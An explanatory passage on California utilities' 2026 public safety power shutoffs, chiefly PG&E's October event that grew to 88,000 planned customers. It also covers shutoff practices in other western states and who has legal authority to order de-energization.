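### The shutoffs of 2026

The January 2025 windstorm brought shutoffs mainly to Southern California, but in 2026 the larger ones were PG&E's.

| Date in 2026 | Utility | Customers who lost power |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | PG&E | 5,186 |
| July 26–29 | SCE | 65 |
| September 12 | PG&E | Thousands |
| October 10–11 | PG&E | At least about 3,000 |
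| From October 14 | PG&E | Nearly 70,000 |

The July shutoff was PG&E's second in about a month. Claims Journal's *PG&E Says Power Shutoffs Required in California on Wildfire Risk* (2026) reported on July 15 that it was certain to affect Monterey, San Benito and San Luis Obispo counties and likely to affect seven more. The September figure comes from CBS News' *Thousands lose power in Northern California as PG&E begins public safety shutoffs* (2026).

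October was busier, and PG&E had barely finished one weekend shutoff when it began planning another. The second could cut off about 3,000 of the same customers again, according to CBS News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS* (2026). On October 13, PG&E (2026) warned about 30,000 customers in 22 counties that they might lose power. By the next morning, the plan covered 88,000 customers in parts of 29 counties, as Moreno (2026) announced for the company in *Planned PG&E Public Safety Power Shutoff Event Now Includes 88,000 Customers*. Five of the counties were in the Bay Area, according to KQED's *88,000 PG&E Customers Could Lose Power* (2026).

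The plan had almost tripled in about a day, and the shutoff began on October 14. Any customer PG&E added that morning would have had well under the 24 hours' notice that the Commission's timetable calls for. PG&E had the same problem in October 2019, when it enlarged a shutoff the day before most of the cuts, and better forecasting has evidently not removed it.

Nearly 70,000 customers lost power, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026). If that is close to the final count, about a fifth of the customers in the planned shutoff kept their power. On the second day, PG&E expected to restore power to some Bay Area customers early, according to Gary's *PG&E safety power shutoff enters day 2* (2026). Later in the month, the company warned customers in seven northern counties that more shutoffs were likely.

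The mid-October shutoff was about one-fourteenth the size of PG&E's largest in 2019. But it cut off more than 13 times as many customers as the one in July, and may have come close to PG&E's total for all of 2024. PG&E must still have had most of its switches and covered wire in October, so the weather must explain much of the difference from July. This supports the view that mild seasons accounted for much of the earlier decline.

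### Other states, and who can order a shutoff

Utilities in other western states began using safety shutoffs after fires in their own territories. Portland General Electric cut power near Mount Hood in September 2020, as a windstorm spread fires across Oregon. PacifiCorp did not cut power in the same storm, and in 2023 a jury found it grossly negligent over several of the fires. Xcel Energy's first such shutoff in Colorado, in April 2024, affected about 55,000 customers.

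Oregon, Utah and Nevada, for example, have legal arrangements broadly similar to California's. They require utilities to prepare wildfire plans that include procedures for de-energizing lines. The state reviews the plan, and the company decides whether to shut off power on a given day. The PacifiCorp verdict also gave utilities in other states a strong reason to shut off power, even without California's doctrine of inverse condemnation.

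The Commission's rules don't give a fire chief, a county or any other outside body the power to order a shutoff. Firefighters can ask a utility to cut power to a line while they work near it. A city that owns its electric company is different, because its governing board controls the lines. The governor's emergency powers might allow the governor to order a shutoff, but the utilities themselves decided on the shutoffs since 2003.

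The events of January 7 show why fire officials might be given authority to order shutoffs, and why that would be difficult. By 6 p.m. the county fire department had answered 30 calls about wires in Altadena, so it had good evidence that the local lines were failing, but it had no authority to order SCE to shut them off. A fire chief with that authority might have shut off power to Altadena in the afternoon. But the chief would have had much less basis for shutting off the transmission lines in the canyon, because only SCE and the grid operator could work out which other lines would overload as a result.
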